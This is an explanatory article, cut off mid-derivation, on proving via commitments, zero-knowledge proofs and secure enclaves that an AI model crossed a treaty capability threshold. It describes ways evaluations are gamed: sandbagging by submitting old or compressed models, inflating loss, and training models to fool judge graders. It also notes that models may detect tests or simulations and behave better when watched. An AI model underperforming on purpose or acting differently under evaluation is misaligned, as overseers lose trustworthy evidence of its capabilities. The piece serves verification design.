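# Cryptographic and secure-enclave attestation that an AI model crossed a capability threshold

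## Proving a capability finding while the evidence stays secret

Capability attestation means producing checkable evidence of how an artificial intelligence (AI) model performed on a test, without revealing the model, the test or the full result. Interest in it comes mainly from work on international AI agreements. An agreement may impose a duty that depends on what a model can do, while the evidence is held by a company or state with good reasons to keep it private. The proposed methods draw on cryptography and processor design, and some of the ideas behind them come from earlier work on nuclear arms control.

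A hypothetical treaty between rival states sets a *capability threshold*, a stated level of performance on stated tests that triggers an obligation. Once any party's model correctly answers 160 of 200 questions on making biological weapons, every party must stop training more capable models. A company in State A finds that its newest model scores 171. State A now has to convince State B, which is training its own models and suspects that State A invented the score to make it stop. State A is the *prover*, the party that holds the model and produces the evidence, and State B is the *verifier*, the party that checks it. The evidence is an *attestation*, which State B can check and which shows that a stated computation took place on stated inputs.

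A *crossing claim* is the claim that a model reached the threshold. A state might fake one to freeze a competitor's development. A *non-crossing claim* is the claim that a model did not reach the threshold, which a state might fake to keep training. Non-crossing claims are harder to support because a low score may only mean that the tests failed to bring out the model's full ability.

The treaty could avoid much of this trouble by limiting something easier to observe than capability, such as the amount of computation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that restricts the scale of training. But limits on computation become less effective over time, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such controls, explains why. Developers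 now build strong reasoning models with a fraction of the computation that earlier ones needed. A developer can also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays under the limit. The survey concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting any cap on training computation and must eventually add tests of capability or output. Those tests would bring back the problem of secret evidence.

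### Who hides what

The developer's main secret is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. The developer also guards the architecture, the design that determines how the weights combine to produce an answer. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that companies guard this information because they fear competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage, and that states similarly fear other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

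State A's government therefore wants to hide the weights and the architecture too. It would also prefer to disclose only that the score was at least 160, because scores of 171 and 199 both cross the threshold but would mean different things to a foreign defence ministry.

The test author, perhaps a weapons laboratory or a public AI safety institute, needs to hide the questions for two reasons, according to Harack. A test of a model's insight into biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a prover that has seen the questions can "teach to the test" by training the model to produce the right results on those items only. State B may well have written some of the questions itself, in which case State A could also learn from them what State B's weapons scientists know. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025)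 use the term *mutual privacy* for the general requirement that both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets be protected during the same test.

Partners who trust each other have already had to work around secret evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that flags dangerous nuclear questions. Because the agency could not release classified information and Anthropic could not release its users' data, they generated hundreds of artificial test cases from example prompts the agency provided. This arrangement is sensible between partners, but it would not be enough for a treaty whose threshold refers to specific questions, because State B would have to accept that performance on the artificial questions matches performance on the real ones.

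Later trials used real material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from the non-profit OpenMined, describes a small first pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. The pilot ran a biology test set inside protected hardware on an open model, which stood in for Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each gave it unreleased prompts. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the responses. Two-sided secrecy therefore works in practice between cooperating organisations. However, the protected hardware was in Google's own cloud, and a hostile state would object to that more than the invited evaluators did.

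### Why the simple ways out fail

Publishing the weights, questions and answers would let anyone repeat the test, but it would also give everyone a model with weapons knowledge, and the questions could never be used for a fair test again.

Giving the model to State B alone is little better, because State B would then have the capability that the treaty exists to contain, and State A could not check what State B did with it or whether it reported the score honestly. Sending inspectors to State A's laboratory reduces these risks, but inspectors remember what they see. Harack argues that code has an advantage over inspectors because both sides can examine every byte of a program and confirm that it keeps and transmits nothing beyond the agreed result.

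The only remaining evidence is the developer's word. Anthropic publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). This is a much bigger problem for a rival government than for the domestic public, because the rival has to consider that State A's authorities may have written the report or told the company what to leave out.

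Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty for decades. They must become confident that an object is a real warhead while learning nothing about its design, a requirement that *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* calls a paradox. The older remedy is an "information barrier", a device that takes the sensitive measurement, keeps it hidden, and shows the inspector a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) reviews such systems, including one that closely resembles a capability threshold. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a scheme that would confirm only the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass, and limits on its mix of isotopes. A yes-or-no verdict protects the exact figure, but Glaser and colleagues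 point out that once the parties fix the threshold values, the host knows exactly which forms of cheating will go unnoticed, just as an AI developer that knows the threshold is 160 can aim for 159.

### The policy setting in 2026

No such treaty is in force, but during 2026 people inside the AI companies began to ask for the tools that one would need. In July, 1,171 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan whose last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, and described checking compliance as a serious challenge. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had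 also said that development must slow down. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company did not settle where the first limit should lie or who would check. Few of these proposals involve a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international deal. The problem of proof is much the same whether a threshold triggers a halt or a demand for safeguards. Governments have been less receptive. Beijing dismissed the September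 calls, and according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the White House accord of that month left companies to police themselves. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. If so, the lack of tools is part of the reason there is no treaty. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, call such tools essential and the science behind them nascent.

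### The basic tools

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

This makes a hash useful as a *commitment*, a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. State A can publish the hash of its weights before the test. If it later swaps in another model, the hashes will not match. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that commits to both the model and the private inputs in this way, and states that the hashes reveal nothing about the private values. That is close enough to true for a file as large and unpredictable as a set of weights, but not for anything an outsider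 could guess. A test of 200 questions has only 201 possible scores, so State B could hash every one and see which matched. To commit to a short value, State A therefore combines it with a long random number before hashing, and keeps that number secret until it wants to open the commitment.

A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature with that key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce it. A valid signature on the statement "the score was at least 160" shows who vouched for the statement, but a reader's confidence that it is true still depends on how much they trust the signer.

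A *zero-knowledge proof* removes some of that dependence. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced it in the 1980s. Ordinary proofs reveal more. For example, the natural way to prove that a number is not prime is to write down its factors. Glaser and colleagues explain the alternative with marbles. Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that they hold equal numbers without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If every pair matches, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals are equal, he is persuaded that the bags were equal too. He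 learns almost nothing else about the bags, because he doesn't know how many marbles the last two buckets held at the start.

Suppose Alice is cheating and the bags hold 40 and 45 marbles. She can hide the difference only by putting five extra marbles in the first bucket of one pair and hoping that Bob leaves that pair for last, which he does one time in ten. If they run the whole procedure three times with fresh buckets, her chance of passing every round is one in a thousand. Bob can demand as many rounds as he likes, so a false statement passes only with negligible probability. Cryptographers call this property *soundness*. Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented a warhead version in which the inspector chooses at random which of two prepared detectors goes with which object, and confidence rises from 50% after the first round to 95% after the fifth.

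For an AI model, the statement to prove would be that the weights behind one commitment correctly answered at least 160 of the questions behind another. Such a proof is possible in principle because a model's answer is the result of a calculation, though a very long one. But according to FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model.

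A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-based alternative that requires less computation. It is an isolated environment inside a processor, designed to hide code and data from everyone outside it, including the machine's owner. State A could load its weights, State B could load its questions in encrypted form, and only the agreed verdict would come out. To show State B that the enclave is running the right program, the processor produces a signed report, a procedure called *remote attestation*. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how this lets an outsider confirm that a given output came from a specific model in a specific enclave configuration.

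*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out steps for a public funding agency that would apply here with little change. The processor hashes the program, weights, marking scheme and security settings it has loaded. It then signs the combined hash with a timestamp and a fresh random value, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. An outside checker compares the signed hash with a public list of approved hashes. The agency signed and logged that list when it adopted its policy, so nobody can change the approved configuration later without being noticed. The signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer, which makes the manufacturer's key the *root of trust*, the component that every later check assumes is secure. That is a large assumption between two great powers. Harack thinks enclaves are good enough for commercial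 models but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. One alternative Harack describes is to move the checking to an extremely secure data centre that both sides oversee.

### Three questions for the verifier

State B can doubt, among other things, that the computation ran as stated, meaning that these weights produced these answers to these questions and that the program counted the answers correctly. Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves are both designed to settle this. Disputes about them concern how much computation the proofs require and whether the enclave hardware can be trusted.

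State B can also ask whether the run measured the capability, since cryptography cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If the company had trained its model on the 200 questions in advance, a valid proof of 171 correct answers would show only that the model had memorised them. State B would then halt its training because of a model that may know very little about biological weapons.

Finally, State B needs to know whether the right model was tested. A commitment fixes one particular file, and State A chose the file. If State A claims that no model has reached the threshold, the obvious way to cheat is to submit last year's model and hide the new one. According to the workshop report, current methods can probably prove which version of a model is running, so an auditor could tell whether the model in service is the one that outside evaluators tested. That would help with models that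 State B can query or whose data centres it knows about, but not with a model kept at a site unknown to State B.

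## The steps of an attested evaluation and the tests that fit them

State B can check that a computation ran as stated only if the two sides have written down beforehand exactly what has to run. For a crossing claim, they would write that there exist weights *W* and tests *T* such that:

1. *W* matches the published commitment C_W;
2. *T* matches the published commitment C_T;
3. the harness *H*, run on *W* and *T* with agreed randomness ρ, gives a score of at least τ.

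The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and collects its answers. *T* covers the questions, the answer key and the grader, the program or model that marks each answer. The random string ρ (rho) determines which questions the model gets and the outcome of each random choice in its answers. The threshold is τ (tau). On a pass-or-fail test, the score is the share of items the model passes.

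*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) sets out nearly the same statement for commercial models. A provider publishes a hash of its private weights, an aggregate score, and a proof that the model with that hash earned that score on a given dataset. The dataset is public, because a customer who doubts a vendor's benchmark figures has no reason to hide the benchmark. A treaty test has secret questions, so its statement also needs C_T. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that keeps both sides' inputs private. It runs in a secure enclave and ties the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to a single result.

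A crossing claim can be stated with "there exist" because one model and one harness that reach the threshold τ are enough to establish it. Reversing the inequality gives a weaker non-crossing claim, because it covers only one run, in which the model may have underperformed.

Both sides also have to agree on who supplies *H*. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a "clean room" to which the auditor brings the dataset and the evaluation code, while the laboratory brings the weights and its own inference harness. This arrangement is reasonable for a laboratory that guards its serving software. Under a treaty, however, a state could fake a crossing by using a secret harness to pass the questions to a different model or a team of biologists. State A would have to publish the harness, or else place its secret parts under C_W with the weights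 and run everything without an outside connection.

The numerical format of the weights can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge. A copy compressed to 4-bit numbers scored 51.4% in the enclave. The 16-bit version scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics processor, where it also had more room for context. With a threshold of 55%, only the 16-bit version would have crossed. Their protocol includes an optional step in which the enclave compresses the model itself and attests that the copy came from the original. Testing the compressed copy is harmless for a crossing claim, since the original would probably do at least as well. For a non-crossing claim it is a serious weakness, because the copy can fail a test that the original would pass.

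### From the commitments to the verdict

The order of the steps matters because most of the available cheats consist of choosing one ingredient after seeing another.

State A begins by hashing its weights, together with anything else it supplies in secret, and publishing the resulting commitment, C_W. Without this step, it could wait for the questions, train a copy of the model on them overnight and submit the copy. The commitment does not prevent State A from training on questions it obtained before committing.

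The test author then publishes C_T, a commitment to the whole question bank, the answer key and the grader. If State B wrote the test, this stops it from changing the answer key after seeing a result it dislikes. Neither commitment reveals its contents, so they can be published in either order, as long as both are public before anyone opens either.

State A may still suspect that the hidden questions are unfair. State B wants to keep training, and it could fill the bank with questions that have no right answer so that no rival's claim to have crossed the threshold succeeds. The two sides could check for this by opening a random sample of the bank, inspecting it and discarding it. If 5% of the questions are defective, a sample of 100 will miss all of them less than 1% of the time. The check uses up those 100 questions, and for a weapons test the inspectors would need security clearances that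 both states accept.

The next step is to draw the items and random seeds, and neither side may control the draw. State A and State B each pick a long random number and publish a commitment to it. After both commitments are public, both sides open them, and a fixed formula combines the two numbers into ρ. If either side picked honestly, the other could not have predicted ρ when it committed. The side that opens last can still work out ρ before opening its number and could refuse to open it if it dislikes the result, so the treaty would have to count a refusal against the side that refused.

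The draw stops a prover from running the evaluation several times in private and reporting only the result it prefers. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model in three machine configurations and recorded MMLU scores of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attribute the differences to random sampling in the model's answers. With a threshold of 50%, a prover free to choose among those runs could have supported a claim that the model was above the threshold or a claim that it was below.

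Then the model answers the drawn questions. Someone could cheat at this step by substituting answers from another source or by dropping the runs that went badly. Either a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave's signed report provides evidence that the committed model produced these answers.

Grading leaves room for manipulation. In the enclave run, Llama's score rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when Schnabl and colleagues left out the responses that their program could not parse. A prover that could decide after the run whether such responses count as failures could change this score by six percentage points. The grader under C_T must therefore include rules for blank answers, refusals, timeouts and badly formatted responses.

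The program compares the score with τ, which both sides fixed before the draw so that neither could change it afterwards. It then releases one bit, yes or no, attached to C_W, C_T, ρ and τ. South and colleagues discuss what happens when a prover releases more. The simplest way to publish their proofs is to bundle one for each test item, which lets outsiders compute any measure they like, including ones the provider never intended. Their example is a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy that turns out to work much better on white and male faces. The bundle would also let a competitor train an imitation of the model on its outputs. South and colleagues describe a more private option, which adds a proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final metric, but it takes more computation and someone has to audit the code that calculates the metric.

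State A could still cheat by running the whole procedure several times and publishing only the favourable verdict. Schnabl and colleagues publish their results to a transparency log, a public record of attestations. For a treaty, the log should also record each attempt when State A commits, so that a missing verdict is visible.

The commitment to the weights remains useful after the test. In South and colleagues' scheme, someone who receives an output from a deployed model can challenge the provider to prove that it came from a model with the same hash as the tested one. If recipients challenge outputs at random, the provider cannot substitute another model without risking detection.

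Software for chaining these steps has begun to appear. *Cove* is a framework for audits in which several parties that distrust each other contribute weights, code or data. Its components can be combined into the kind of two-sided capability check that State A and State B need, but the end-to-end demonstration covered the simpler case of a confidential benchmark.

### A test of 400 items

Suppose the threshold is a 50% pass rate, the draw selects 400 items from a large bank, and the model passes 230 of them, or 57.5%. The treaty presumably concerns the model's ability on questions of this kind and not on these 400 in particular, so the sample leaves some uncertainty. The standard error of the pass rate is √(0.575 × 0.425 / 400), or about 0.0247. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a one-sided 95% lower bound:

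0.575 − 1.645 × 0.0247 ≈ 0.534

State B can therefore be fairly confident that the true pass rate is above 53.4%, so the crossing claim holds with some margin.

The committed program can include this calculation, so that the released bit means "the lower bound exceeds 50%". With 400 items, this requires at least 217 passes. A non-crossing claim held to the same standard requires 183 or fewer. Scores from 184 to 216 establish neither, so the treaty has to specify what happens in that range. If a halt requires 217 passes, a model with a true pass rate of 55% will avoid it about 36% of the time, but if 200 passes are enough, a model with a true rate of exactly 50% will trigger it about half the time. Deciding which error is worse is a political choice, and it would be better to make it openly than to leave it to whoever writes the grading code.

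The joint draw stops the prover from trying several draws in secret and submitting the best. On the same numbers, a model with a true rate of 50% passes 217 or more items in about one draw out of 20, so a prover that could choose the best of 20 draws would have roughly a 64% chance of a false crossing claim.

The formula assumes the items are independent, but test authors often write several variants of one question. If the 400 items came in 40 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same family, the standard error would nearly double and the lower bound would fall to 49.7%. The 230 passes would then no longer support the claim. State A cannot see the questions, so it cannot check for this itself. The test author would have to declare the families under C_T, and the program would have to draw and count by family.

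### What repeated verdicts give away

State B learns very little about the model from a single verdict. But if it can ask for the same run to be compared with different thresholds, it can find the exact score with at most nine verdicts. A 400-item test has 401 possible scores, and each well-chosen question halves the range, so nine are enough because 2⁹ is 512. For the model with 230 passes, State B would ask whether the score is at least 201 (yes), 301 (no), 251 (no), 226 (yes), 238 (no), 232 (no), 229 (yes), 230 (yes) and 231 (no).

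State B could learn even more by choosing the test items. If a test has one item and a threshold of 100%, the verdict shows whether the model answered that item correctly. State B could repeat this with different questions to map the model's knowledge of weapons design.

Repeated verdicts can also reveal parts of the answer key to the prover. Suppose a model scores exactly at the threshold, and State A submits a series of copies, each altered to answer one question differently. Whenever a change turns a right answer into a wrong one, the verdict flips, and State A learns that the original answer was right. State A would need to know or guess the question first, but this could be a practical attack on a multiple-choice test whose questions have leaked and whose answer key is still secret.

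None of this breaks the cryptography, since every verdict is a true answer to a permitted question. The treaty therefore has to provide the protection. It can fix one value of τ, limit the number of verdicts for each committed model, and require a fresh draw whenever State A commits to a new model. State B would still learn roughly when State A's models crossed the threshold, which is the information the treaty is meant to provide.

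### Perplexity on committed text

Tests differ in how much of what determines the score lies inside the committed computation. By that standard, *perplexity* is the best fit. A language model reads a text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The *loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

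*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a crossing claim here would be that the loss is at or below τ.

A perplexity test has no answers to grade, and the model makes no random choices. The model also has the whole text in advance and can process it in parallel, whereas South and colleagues need a separate proof for each token that a model generates. The parties don't have to agree on a thinking budget, because letting a model reason at length does not lower its perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

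In late 2026 perplexity also became the leading candidate for a shared limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that modern AI systems mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that developers should adopt perplexity as a common metric for safety standards. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models (before any later training) on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

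On 30 November, OpenAI called for agreed limits and proposed perplexity as the measure. Constantin reported that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and tied the first limit to whether people could still monitor the models.

The measure is useful because it condenses broad ability into one number, saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks, and is available before the later stages of training, when a model may become more dangerous. A one-bit verdict could also keep that number private. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and a state would have the same worry.

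Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

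*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the post, illustrates this with figures that show loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

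A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's data, where three successive Claude Sonnet models had practically identical losses of 0.279 while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily make loss look worse without weakening the finished model. They can change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, add other training objectives, or test on text formatted differently from the training data. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a developer gives up nothing by inflating it. To get a worse score on a capability index, a developer would have to ship a worse product or lie.

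*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could hide a model's capability. A very capable model could probably do without the letter Z, but if it assigns Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An attestation of that perplexity would still be cryptographically valid. Auditors would spot this trick, but subtler ones are likely, and catching them may require reading the training code and data or retraining the model to bring out what the company suppressed. The protocol gives State B much less access than that.

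Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. An automated audit of four Claude models given the same later training found less misaligned behaviour in those with larger base models. Scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan concedes that this is weak evidence. The largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of the audit.

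Scores are also hard to compare across developers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that they depend on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one model cuts a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225, and another cuts it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.05, for a total of 210. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token. A treaty should therefore define the score as total loss divided by the number of characters, which removes this distortion. The models also need to be tested on the same text. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the companies used different data, so the two figures can't be compared. OpenAI's own code would be unsuitable for a treaty because a prover that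 owns the test text can train on it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

A developer that overstates its model's loss can delay the point at which the model appears to reach a limit, but the delay is shorter when loss is falling quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Overstating loss by 0.01 would gain a developer a little over three weeks at the recent rate, compared with more than five months at the old rate.

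Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because they expect people to notice flagrant gaming and amend the standard. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Perplexity is reasonable evidence that a base model has reached a given level, but poor evidence that a finished system has not. Nearly all the tricks raise the loss, so they help a state that wants to deny a crossing. Faking a low loss on secret, newly written text is much harder, because the model has to predict that text. A state might manage it by training a narrow model that predicts this type of text well but can do little else, which is a reason to commit to varied text.

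### Questions with checkable answers

*Multiple-choice tests* are almost as easy to attest. The program can pick whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, which involves no randomness. If the model may reason before it answers, the computation becomes much longer and needs seeds, but grading still means comparing two letters.

The threshold τ has to allow for guessing and for mistakes in the answer key. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will score 50% on average. Understanding AI reports that around 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, and that a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. If a treaty set τ at 95% on such a test, no model could cross it without cheating, and one that did would probably have memorised the faulty key. People eventually find these errors in a public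 benchmark, but in a secret one the only outsiders who could find them are those who inspect the opened sample.

*Answers that a program can check* come closer to useful work. A mathematics problem may have a single numerical answer, and a coding task may come with tests that the submitted code must pass. South and colleagues ran a small language model on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but note that benchmarks with such elaborate grading need their own version of the proof that combines the results. The statement must cover running the code that the model wrote, as well as the model's own calculation. If a test allows ten seconds, a correct but slow program may pass on one machine and fail on another, so the limit should be a number of instructions. The submitted code might also attack the grader. Schnabl and colleagues run both the model and the test code in a sandbox,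 a sealed compartment, so that neither can tamper with the part of the system that records the result.

*Answers graded by another model* cover things that no simple program can grade, such as the quality of a research plan. Schnabl and colleagues list benchmarks of this type, including some that use a small classifier to judge whether a response is toxic. C_T must cover the judge's weights, instructions and random seeds, and the attestation must cover both models. If the judge is as large as the model being tested, this could double the work.

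The judge's errors shift the effective threshold. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. A model that is right 46% of the time will then have a measured pass rate just above 50%, and a large enough test would wrongly show that it had crossed a 50% threshold. Human experts can estimate the error rates on a sample, and the program can correct for them. But the rates may differ for a model that has learned which answers the judge tends to accept. A state faking a crossing has a strong reason to train its model to give persuasive wrong answers, so the judge should stay as secret as the questions.

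### Agents, tools and human participants

Many of the abilities that worry governments show up in long *agent tasks*, where a model works for hours, writes and runs programs, searches the web and recovers from its own mistakes. These tasks fit the protocol badly because part of the computation happens elsewhere. When the model queries a website, the reply comes from a server that no commitment covers. State A could run that server or pay someone to put the answer on it.

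The test author can avoid this by including in C_T a closed copy of everything the task needs. This might contain a file system, web pages and a simulated company network. The evaluation is then a fixed computation again, although a very long one. But the copy will lack most of what the real internet offers, which may limit the model's performance, and a capable model may detect that it is in a simulation. Alternatively, outside services could sign their replies, but State B would then have to trust every service the model consults.

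There are also fewer tasks, because each takes so long to build and run. A model that passes 23 of 40 tasks has the same 57.5% pass rate as one that passes 230 of 400, but its 95% lower bound is only about 44.6%, so the result does not show that the true rate is above 50%. Some evaluators instead express an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person takes. A treaty could use such a threshold, but the human times come from trials outside the computation, and both states would have to accept them as inputs.

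*Trials with human participants* mostly cannot be attested, although they may provide the most direct evidence of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes an exercise in which novices simulate a core sequence of steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, to measure how much the model improves their success rate.

State A could prove that the committed model wrote the advice that the participants received. The two states could also assign people to groups by a joint random draw and commit to the scoring rules in advance. State B would still need observers in the room to check that the participants were really novices, that the unaided group tried as hard as the aided group, and that the person scoring the laboratory work was honest, because no proof about the model's computation can show any of these things.

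The test also needs many participants. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 18 of 50 succeed with it, the improvement is 16 percentage points, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is only about 1.5 points. If a treaty set its threshold at a 10-point improvement, confirming that a 16-point improvement exceeded it would require several hundred participants, all recruited and supervised in a way that the rival state accepts.

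## How a zero-knowledge proof shows what a hidden model answered

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, repeating the same calculation for each. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through several dozen layers that mostly multiply them by the weights, and ends with a score for every token it could write next. Under the simplest rule, *greedy decoding*, it adds the token with the highest score to the text. To prove that a committed model gave a particular answer, State A has to show that it did this arithmetic correctly with the committed weights, without revealing them to State B.

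### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a few significant digits of each number and rounds after every step, so the order of the steps affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010. The order of additions in a real model can depend on the software and on how many requests the machine handles at once, so the same prompt may give slightly different scores from one run to the next. In *Sable*, which describes a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, Solberg (2026) points out that one changed token changes every token after it.

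A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, so the prover builds an *integer surrogate*, a version of the model rewritten in integer arithmetic. In Sable, each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, scaled by a power of two. Every rounding step follows a fixed rule, and tables of precomputed values replace functions such as the exponential. If the model picks tokens at random, the randomness comes from a seed that depends on a number the verifier chose.

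The proof works modulo a prime (2,130,706,433 in Sable), which means that it keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. A false equation therefore passes if its two sides differ by a multiple of the prime. In Solberg's example, from a step that rescales a row of numbers, 130,050 × 16,384 equals 2,130,739,200, which leaves a remainder of 32,767. Without a further check, a prover could use 32,767 in place of the full product. Sable therefore also proves size limits for the numbers in each equation, so that an equation that holds modulo the prime also holds in ordinary arithmetic.

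### Committing to the calculation

The prover next commits to the weights and to the intermediate results of the run. Sable first applies a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correcting code that doubles the length of a list so that any change to the original alters more than half of the encoded positions. It then hashes the positions in a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes step by step until only a few remain at the top. The prover can later reveal one position together with the hashes that link it to the top, whereas checking one number against a single hash of the whole file would require the rest of the file. Because any change affects so many positions, revealing a modest number of them at random will expose a list that doesn't match.

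With further steps, the prover can also show the value of a weighted sum of all the committed numbers, where the verifier's random choices determine the coefficients. The verifier needs this value at the end of the next procedure.

### The sumcheck protocol on four numbers

Most of a model's work consists of sums of products. Suppose one such sum multiplies the activations (the numbers passing through the network) 1, 3, 2, 4 by the weights 1, 2, 3, 5:

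1×1 + 3×2 + 2×3 + 4×5 = 33

State B has only commitments to the two lists, and State A claims that the answer is 33. The *sumcheck protocol* lets State B check the claim without doing the sum.

State A splits each list in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half, at X = 0, to the matching number in the second half, at X = 1. The activations give the lines 1 + X and 3 + X, and the weights give 1 + 2X and 2 + 3X. State A multiplies matching lines, adds the results and sends State B the polynomial:

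*g*(X) = (1 + X)(1 + 2X) + (3 + X)(2 + 3X) = 7 + 14X + 5X²

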